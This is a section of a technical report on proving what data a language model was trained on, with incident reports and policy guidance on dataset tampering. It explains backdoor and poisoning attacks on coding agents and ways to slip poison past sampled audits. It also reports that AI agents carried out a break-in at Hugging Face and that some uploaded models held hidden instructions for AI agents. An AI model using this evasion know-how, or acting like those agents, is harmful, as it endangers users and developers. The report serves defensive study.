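The cheapest answer is a training record. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, the training program makes an entry after each step, or at chosen points, with the documents it used and a hash of the resulting weights, the numbers that the model learns. It then links the entries into a chain:

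h_t = SHA-256( h_(t−1) ‖ entry_t ).

Nobody can change an old entry without changing every later value in the chain. But a dishonest trainer can write a false entry, and the chain will protect it as well as a true one. The dataset's Merkle root covers only document identifiers, so unless these are hashes of the text, someone could rewrite a document without changing the root. The tests used 12 training examples per subject and a simple classifier, so they show little about the computing resources needed at scale.

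### Re-running part of the training

An auditor can test whether the entries are true by repeating some of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to do this for language models. They call the goal "proof-of-training-data": a procedure that a trainer will pass with high probability only by naming the true dataset. The trainer hands over the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor retrains from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁ on the data that supposedly came next and gets Ŵᵢ. The segment passes if

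‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) < ε.

The formula divides the gap between the two results by the average distance the weights moved. The tolerance ε is necessary because computers rarely reproduce a training run exactly.

A trainer might invent a history that passes this test, for example by choosing starting weights close to the finished model, or by arranging false data so that it leads there. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random starting weights and the order of the data from a seed that depends on the whole dataset:

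s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r ),

where r is a short random number that the trainer picks. Changing one bit of one record produces a completely different order, so the trainer can't design records to suit a known sequence.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the auditor also uses a lighter test that covers every segment. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. The auditor measures this effect on a sample of records and checks that the improvement appears at the right checkpoint. With a 1% sample, the test takes about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. In experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, it exposed trainers who had skipped even small parts of the declared data.

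It cannot expose additions, because the auditor doesn't know which extra records to test. Retraining can, but only if the auditor picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues say their method misses modest additions in a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors, so it could easily miss an attack that uses 250 documents.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close the gap by checking steps at random while the training is still going on. A separate program on the trainer's machine builds a certificate as follows:

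1. Before each step, it records a sketch of the model's weights, a hash of the optimiser's state (running averages that help determine how far to move the weights), and hashes of the next batch of data.
2. The machine carries out the step, and the program records the new sketch and hash.
3. A random number, derived from everything on record so far, selects the step for checking with a probability of 1%. The trainer has already committed to the result and so can't cheat only in unchecked steps.
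4. If it selects the step, the program repeats the calculation and compares the sketch, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the entry together with a hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key before the next entry.

The sketch must be quick to compute at every step and tolerate small rounding differences between machines. The program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with fewer columns and records a hash of the product. For example, if one row of θ has the weights 0.2, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.4, and Q has a single column in which every entry is ½, the product is 0.6. Changing any one weight changes the product, but raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 does not. With l columns, a change to a row must alter at least l + 1 weights to leave the sketch unchanged. If a row has 2,048 weights and Q has 21 columns, that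 means at least 22 weights. Anyone who receives the finished model can compute its sketch and look for it in the certificate.

To support claims about particular documents, the certificate includes a rolling hash of every run of L tokens in the training data:

h = t₁·a^(L−1) + t₂·a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p),

where the t's are the tokens written as numbers, a is a fixed base and p a large prime. An auditor computes the same hashes for a document and searches for them. A match supports the claim that the trainer used the document. If nothing matches and the certificate accounts for every step, the trainer did not use it.

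An answer of "not used" applies only to exact wording, and a trainer could evade the search by changing one token in every L. "Used" means only that the document went into a training step. An update program that the auditor can't inspect might give some documents no weight. A public certificate also lets outsiders test guesses about private text, as they can with plain hashes of names or phone numbers.

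### How strong the guarantee is

Liu and Sharma prove that a certificate with k false steps passes with a probability of at most

(1 − p·g/N)^k,

ignoring the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography. Here p is the share of steps checked, N is the number of weights, and g is the smallest number of weights that a change invisible to the sketch must alter. For p = 1%, two billion weights and g = 22, the bracket differs from 1 by about one part in ten billion. Even 100,000 false steps would then have a limit of 99.999%, so the theorem gives almost no protection against someone who secretly edits a few carefully chosen weights.

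The same proof gives a much better bound for the more likely attack, training on undeclared data. This normally changes the optimiser's state, which the program compares in full, so every checked step exposes it. The chance of escape is then at most 0.99^k:

| Undeclared steps | Chance of escaping all checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

The experiments, on a model with 100 million parameters, agree closely with this theory. The system almost always caught trainers who replaced, added or left out data at the rates that earlier studies found sufficient for poisoning. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over training. The 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly's largest model came to about 420,000 tokens, and a single GPT-2 training step in Choi and colleagues' experiments used 491,520. An attacker could fit all the poison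 into one undeclared step of that size and escape detection 99% of the time. Nobody knows whether a backdoor learned in one step would last. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten undeclared steps, the program would have to check about a quarter of all steps, which would take far more computation.

A dishonest trainer could also repeat the run until the checks happen to miss the undeclared steps. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take about 100 full runs. By their formula, that estimate applies only to a trainer with roughly 460 undeclared steps, and a trainer with one undeclared step would probably succeed on the first attempt. The real protection is their rule that the auditor registers every attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

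They also tested whether an attacker could alter a finished model without changing its sketch. They trained the weights to change the model's output on chosen texts, allowing only weight changes that should have left the sketch the same. The sketch still revealed every altered model they report, and the alterations that changed it least had little effect on the output. These results are somewhat reassuring given the weak bound, though a more skilled attacker might do better.

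The overhead is low. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two graphics processors, each step took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This model is much larger than GPT-2 but far smaller than today's leading models.

All of this depends on the program that builds the certificate, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. The proof assumes that the program can prove it ran correctly. To save time, the working version instead obfuscates its keys and code. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent, which failed to forge a certificate in eight hours. They rightly don't claim that this shows the software is secure, since people have often reverse-engineered obfuscated software.

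### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the trainer's machine. It shows that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the private data in it. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning training, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to a dataset that the trainer has committed to. The proof covers every step, so it fails whenever the trainer swaps in a record from outside the permitted data, skips an update or changes a setting.

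Proving that a model used the signed data takes a lot of computing time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving each training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. These figures are for LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. At that rate, a modest update of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours to prove. Another system in the survey needs only 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four graphics processors, but its developers didn't state the size of the model. At these speeds, proving the training of a large model from scratch is far from practical.

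Some systems save time by proving less. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two that prove only a random sample of the training, so tampering could again escape detection. Xia and colleagues describe one that certifies how well the finished model does on inputs that an auditor chooses. The amount of computation this takes doesn't depend on the length of training, but the certificate would not show which data the model learned from.

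### Trusting the chip

Attested hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter through software. The chip signs a statement identifying exactly which program is running there, so an auditor can confirm that it is the agreed training program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how recent systems extend this protection to graphics processors and the links between them.

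Large datasets don't fit into protected memory, so they must stay on an ordinary disk, where an intruder could change a record after the program checks its signature but before it uses the record. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) solves this by hashing each record as the program reads it and combining the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. The implementation runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips and adds less than 11% to the time of common operations.

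The auditor has to trust both chip makers. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side channels, such as timing differences that can leak keys. This exclusion is a serious limitation here because a dishonest trainer may own the machine.

Older graphics processors have no such protection. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely on a protected ordinary processor is often impractical. The paper's method therefore leaves the heavy work to an unprotected graphics processor and repeats random parts of it in the protected area. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The company records hashes as it trains. The customer later picks blocks covering a few layers and training steps, and a protected processor recomputes them.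 As with Training Witnesses, sampling may miss cheating that occurs in very few places.

### Updating the model every month

The published tests cover single training runs or parts of them, so what follows about repeated updates is inference. If a model is updated monthly, each month's proof shows only that training on that month's data turned the previous month's model into the new one. Anything already hidden in the previous model carries over.

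A trainer can prove that it used a record with only the certificate for the month in which it did so, but proving that it never used the record requires an unbroken chain of certificates back to random starting weights. Each certificate must start from exactly the model that the previous one ended with. Many developers start from somebody else's model, which has no certificate. Liu and Sharma make no guarantee about the starting weights and assume that the auditor can inspect them, but inspecting two billion numbers would not reveal a backdoor. Jin and colleagues assume that the company has published a hash of the original model, which identifies the model but does not show what data it was trained on.

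| Method | Largest test described | What each monthly update would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training record | 12 examples per subject | A chain that continues from last month's final entry, and an honest trainer |
| Sampled retraining, Choi and colleagues | Full method on 124 million parameters | A new seed from each month's data, plus the old data and checkpoints for later audits |
| Training Witnesses | 2.02 billion parameters | A certificate that starts from last month's certified model |
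| Zero-knowledge proof | Single LoRA steps, up to 13 billion parameters | Proofs for all new steps, linked to last month's proof |
| Attested hardware, *PAL\*M* | Large language models on Intel and NVIDIA chips | A signed statement naming last month's model and the new data |

Choi and colleagues discuss training on a sequence of datasets but didn't test it. The trainer derives a new seed from each dataset and continues from the current weights. Each dataset must be large enough that the trainer can't try every possible order. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows that data in advance.

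Under Training Witnesses, a trainer's risk of being caught accumulates over successive updates. A trainer who took five undeclared steps every month would have taken 60 after a year, with a 55% chance that no check had caught any of them. The overhead would stay at about a fifth of the training time per update.

Connecting certificates to the curator's signatures would take further work, because the curator signs records, while the certificate contains hashes of token sequences, which may span two documents. The auditor would have to convert the signed records into tokens exactly as the trainer did. If half of each update consists of old data, the auditor would also have to do this for every earlier version that the old data came from.

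An auditor who wants to retrain a segment from last year needs the records it used, but the curator may have had to erase some of them. The program in Training Witnesses makes its checks during training, so later deletions don't prevent anyone from verifying the certificate. But the certificate would still show that an earlier version of the model had learned from a deleted record. To produce a model without that record in its history, the developer would have to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the record was first used.

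## Reported incidents, official advice and adoption

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far. Real attackers have targeted the sites where people share AI models and data, but in the incidents below they mostly spread malware or stole credentials such as passwords and access keys. Investigators reported no changes to datasets that curators had already approved in any of these cases.

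### A break-in that began with a dataset

Hugging Face runs the main public site for sharing datasets and models. In July 2026 it discovered an intruder in its internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset made one of its servers run the attacker's code while processing the data. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into several other internal systems over a weekend. A system of AI agents carried out the whole attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved.

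A signature or watermark would not have exposed the malicious dataset, because nobody had altered it after its author uploaded it, and the author could have signed it. A user can refuse data from unknown signers, but a site that accepts uploads from the public can't. Hugging Face has since closed the routes that let a dataset run code on its servers.

Signatures would have been more useful after the attack. The company reported that its published software was "verified clean", but for public models and datasets it reported only "no evidence of tampering". The second finding is weaker because it depends on what the logs recorded and where the investigators looked. Dubach similarly argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the attacker may have had the access needed to publish an unauthorised software package, even if none appeared.

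If every curator had signed a manifest with a key kept away from the site, anyone could have checked the datasets without relying on the logs. The public datasets totalled 7.6 petabytes when Ayrey (2026) searched them for leaked credentials in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*. At the slowest speed in the GPT2-XL tests, one ordinary processor would take about nine months to hash them, but a hundred would take less than three days.

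### Working keys in public datasets

Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, scanned 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The credentials included database passwords and keys to cloud accounts. Some would have let a stranger change software or data that other people download.

| What the credential allows | Number found |
|---|---|
| Uploading software images to Docker Hub | 318 |
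| Writing to Hugging Face | 237 |
| Writing to code repositories on GitHub | 223 |
| Changing automated build steps on GitHub | 130 |
| Administering an organisation on GitHub | 112 |
| Publishing packages through GitHub | 110 |
| Administering an organisation on Hugging Face | 70 |

One credential can appear in several rows. A Hugging Face write token normally covers its owner's datasets as well as models, so a thief could probably have used some of the 237 tokens to tamper with training data. The count doesn't show how many of the owners had published datasets or whether anyone trained on them. These tokens make up only about 0.1% of the credentials in the scan, but an attacker would need only one belonging to the curator of a popular dataset.

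A signature would expose such a thief only if the curator keeps the signing key separate from the Hugging Face account. In that case, the thief could replace the files but not sign the new ones, so the signature check would fail. A fragile watermark would also break unless the thief knew its secret key, but only people with that key could notice the break.

Leaked credentials can remain usable for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers The Stack v3, a collection of code from 224 million public repositories assembled to train language models. In July 2026, nearly a year after the collection closed, 543,699 of the credentials in it still worked. Half of them had been public for more than two years, and the oldest had been public since 2009.

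Cleaning up such a leak can look like tampering. Removing passwords from a dataset changes its hash, so anyone who still checks downloads against the old hash will reject the clean version and accept the one with the passwords. Old copies are also hard to withdraw. Ayrey describes a working key that somebody pasted into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and then in about 18 copies of it. Those copies would still match an old signature even if the curator corrected the original. The owner has to revoke the key, because editing the data can't undo the leak.

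### Malicious packages with signatures

Short-lived keys reduce the harm a leaked key can do. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service issues a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. Someone who steals the key a year later can't use it to sign anything new.

However, an attacker who controls the publishing process at the moment of signing doesn't need an old key. This happened to software in June 2026, as the Miasma worm, a self-copying program, spread. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attackers hijacked the login that an automated system used to publish packages. They released malicious versions of 32 packages under a Red Hat name, with the integrity signatures that users are supposed to look for. The 84 malicious packages that SLSA analysed had the same weakness.

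The worm altered software, but an automated system that publishes datasets could fail in the same way. A monitored public log and a second signature from a person with an offline key, both described earlier, would have made the false releases harder to publish unnoticed.

### An update that activated malware

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads by 27 November 2026. A group called malspark found them by scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained hidden Windows malware, and three had hidden instructions for AI agents that can run commands. Far fewer computers may have been infected, because the download count can include repeat downloads and automated scans.

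The attackers put the malware in model files and uploaded them from their own accounts, so any signature by those accounts would have been valid. They had not changed anybody's training data.

On 26 November, the publisher of the two Windows models added an instruction to start the malware they already contained. Users who stayed with an earlier version, identified by its hash, would not have received the instruction, unlike those who accepted whatever the account had signed most recently. A dataset publisher could misuse updates in the same way, by releasing harmless records for a year and adding poisoned ones once people trusted the updates.

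### Poisoned coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and can run commands on the user's computer, so poisoning them can do more harm than a wrong answer would. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Microsoft's security researchers, discusses attacks during post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant or agent. A poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can cause an agent to run malicious code.

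These two routes call for different checks. If an intruder alters a post-training dataset between the curator and the developer, a signed manifest will expose the change, but if the curator released data that was already poisoned, the signature will be valid. A poisoned checkpoint has the backdoor in its weights before the developer starts training, so all the developer's own data can be clean and correctly signed. A signature on the checkpoint would show whether somebody replaced the file after its release, but not what the model had learned before then.

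*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* measured a related attack in the laboratory. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The attack was more effective on larger models.

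At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, the success rate was still above zero, which could mean the attack only rarely worked. In this experiment the poison was part of the original text, so signing the corpus before training would not have helped. Signing the later datasets would not have helped either, because they were clean.

### Propaganda with an authentic source

Some attempts to influence AI models don't require a break-in or a false identity. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that publish pro-Russian articles in many languages. Many of the articles are false or misleading, and some researchers suspect that the sites exist partly to get these claims into AI models. Checking a signature or fragile watermark would not flag such an article, because it comes from the site that published it and nobody has altered it since.

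Like Carlini and colleagues, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting crawled data only when many websites agree. This could even help the network, because someone who already runs many websites can easily meet the condition. Counting independent owners instead of websites would be better, but owners can hide their connections.

It is hard to tell how much the articles affect what models learn, because a chatbot that repeats a claim from the network may have learned it in training or just found it in a web search. In the laboratory tests of propaganda without a trigger, later fine-tuning removed most of the effect. That is mildly reassuring about training, but it doesn't apply to claims that a chatbot finds by searching.

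### Attacks that nobody reports

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often attackers tamper with training data. In an essay on sabotage of AI systems, Banerjee warns of survivorship bias because the public never hears about the most successful operations. Victims are reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised, and attackers have no reason to disclose their attacks.

With training data, the victim may not know either. A curator who never recorded any hashes can't discover that somebody changed 48 labels, and a backdoored model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for attacks that relied on buying expired domains and found none. Their search is better evidence than a lack of news, but it covered only that kind of attack. If more curators started signing their data, the number of reported incidents might well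 rise at first, because more of them would be discovered.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

Official advice on protecting training data already combines signatures with regular updates. The guidance cited throughout this report comes from the NSA and partners that include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. It isn't binding, and is meant mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

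Put in order, their main recommendations for a dataset are:

1. Before storing new data, check it as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material, and sign it on arrival.
2. Have the person who makes a later revision sign that revision. Use signature schemes that can resist quantum computers, such as ML-DSA or the hash-based scheme that NIST standardised alongside it.
3. Record all changes in a signed, append-only ledger, so that no single party can manipulate the data unnoticed.
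4. Store every lasting change, even a resized or cropped picture, as a new entry with a description of the change. Temporary changes are exempt.
5. Verify the database's certificate whenever a training run uses the data. If the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.
6. Keep monitoring the model and retrain it regularly on current data. Test it again each time new data goes in.

The agencies also recommend that buyers of datasets and models ask for a formal certification that the data contains no known compromised material. Because this covers only known material, a curator who has overlooked poisoned data can give the certification honestly.

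The second recommendation is practical only if one signature can cover many records. If the curator of the billion-record dataset signed each of the 21.5 million monthly changes separately with ML-DSA-65, the signatures would take up 71 gigabytes, a third as much as the changed records. The curator can avoid this by putting the changes in a Merkle tree and signing only its root.

### Where the recommendations conflict

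The agencies ask for an append-only database where feasible but also allow older material to be deleted. An intruder with the operator's rights could therefore delete evidence, and the guidance does not cover how a user should check the data after a deletion.

The curator usually does not need to delete records that are merely out of date, because they can stay in storage and be left out of training. Privacy requests are harder because the contents must be deleted, and only their hashes can stay in the log.

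When corrections are stored as new entries, the incorrect entries stay in the database. In the German tenancy example, the database would contain one page requiring a handwritten signature and another accepting email, and a training program that read every entry would learn both rules. The curator therefore needs to keep and sign a list of the entries that belong to the current training set, with dates where they matter. If the list were unsigned, an intruder could bring back the old rule just by changing the list, and every individual entry would still pass its check.

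The rule about aborting training can also get in the way of regular updates. Suppose that each record has a one-in-ten-billion chance of accidental damage in a given month. With a billion records, the chance that at least one is damaged is

1 − (1 − 10^−10)^(10^9) ≈ 9.5%,

so about one monthly update in ten would stop for an audit without any attack. An intruder who could damage a single record every month could block every update. For a malware detector, which goes out of date quickly, this would be a useful attack in itself.

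The agencies are right to stop the run, because training on data that has failed a check would be worse. But the audit doesn't have to take long. If the curator has kept the Merkle tree, a comparison will show which records changed, and the curator can restore them from a backup and start again. An investigation into how the change happened can continue separately.

The advice on filtering conflicts with the advice on drift. The agencies suggest removing statistically unusual records and near-duplicates before training, but either filter can discard the records that an update is meant to add. The agencies also recommend not storing suspicious data, although investigators may need it later. It would be safer to keep such records in separate storage that no training program can read.

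The agencies also advise adding more harmless data so that it outnumbers a small amount of poison and the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues published results five months later that count against this, because the amount of clean text made little difference to their attack. More clean data can still help for other reasons, but it isn't a reliable way to dilute a backdoor.

The guidance contains no measurements of how well the whole procedure works. It cites research on particular attacks and defences, but doesn't compare organisations that follow the advice with ones that don't. It calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now.

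### Training data under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.

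The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe digital signatures to protect training data from tampering. A signed manifest could help a provider show that nobody changed the data after approval, which is relevant to Article 15, but it wouldn't help meet Article 10 if the records had since become wrong. A provider whose field changes quickly therefore has to update the data as well as protect it.

### From signed models to signed datasets

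Developers already have tools for signing datasets, but the main industry effort began with models. In April 2025 Google and the Sigstore project announced version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, which Sigstore had developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. They recommended that every developer sign models by default and said they hoped to cover datasets later. The OpenSSF format that Maruseac and colleagues described in June 2025 can include datasets in a signed bundle.

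Curators may not use a format for datasets even if it can include them. The best count of adoption in the studies discussed here is for hashes, a simpler measure. Six of ten image datasets added hashes after the warning from Carlini and colleagues, but that figure dates from early 2024 at the latest and doesn't show how many users check them.

Sigstore also proposed building signature checks into sites for sharing models and data, such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. The site would verify each signature on upload and display the result. It could also sign unsigned models. This would probably spread signing much faster than waiting for each publisher to install a tool, and the same approach could work for datasets.

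But a signature from the site, unlike one from the curator, would show only what the site received and whether the files had changed since. The malicious dataset that started the break-in at Hugging Face would have received such a signature, and so would a poisoned update uploaded with a stolen write token.

Sigstore's proposal lets users choose between checking a signature themselves and trusting the site to do it. Trusting the site is easier, but an intruder who controls the site could then alter a dataset and display a successful check next to it. Users who check the curator's signature on their own computers, with a public key from another source, would still notice the change.
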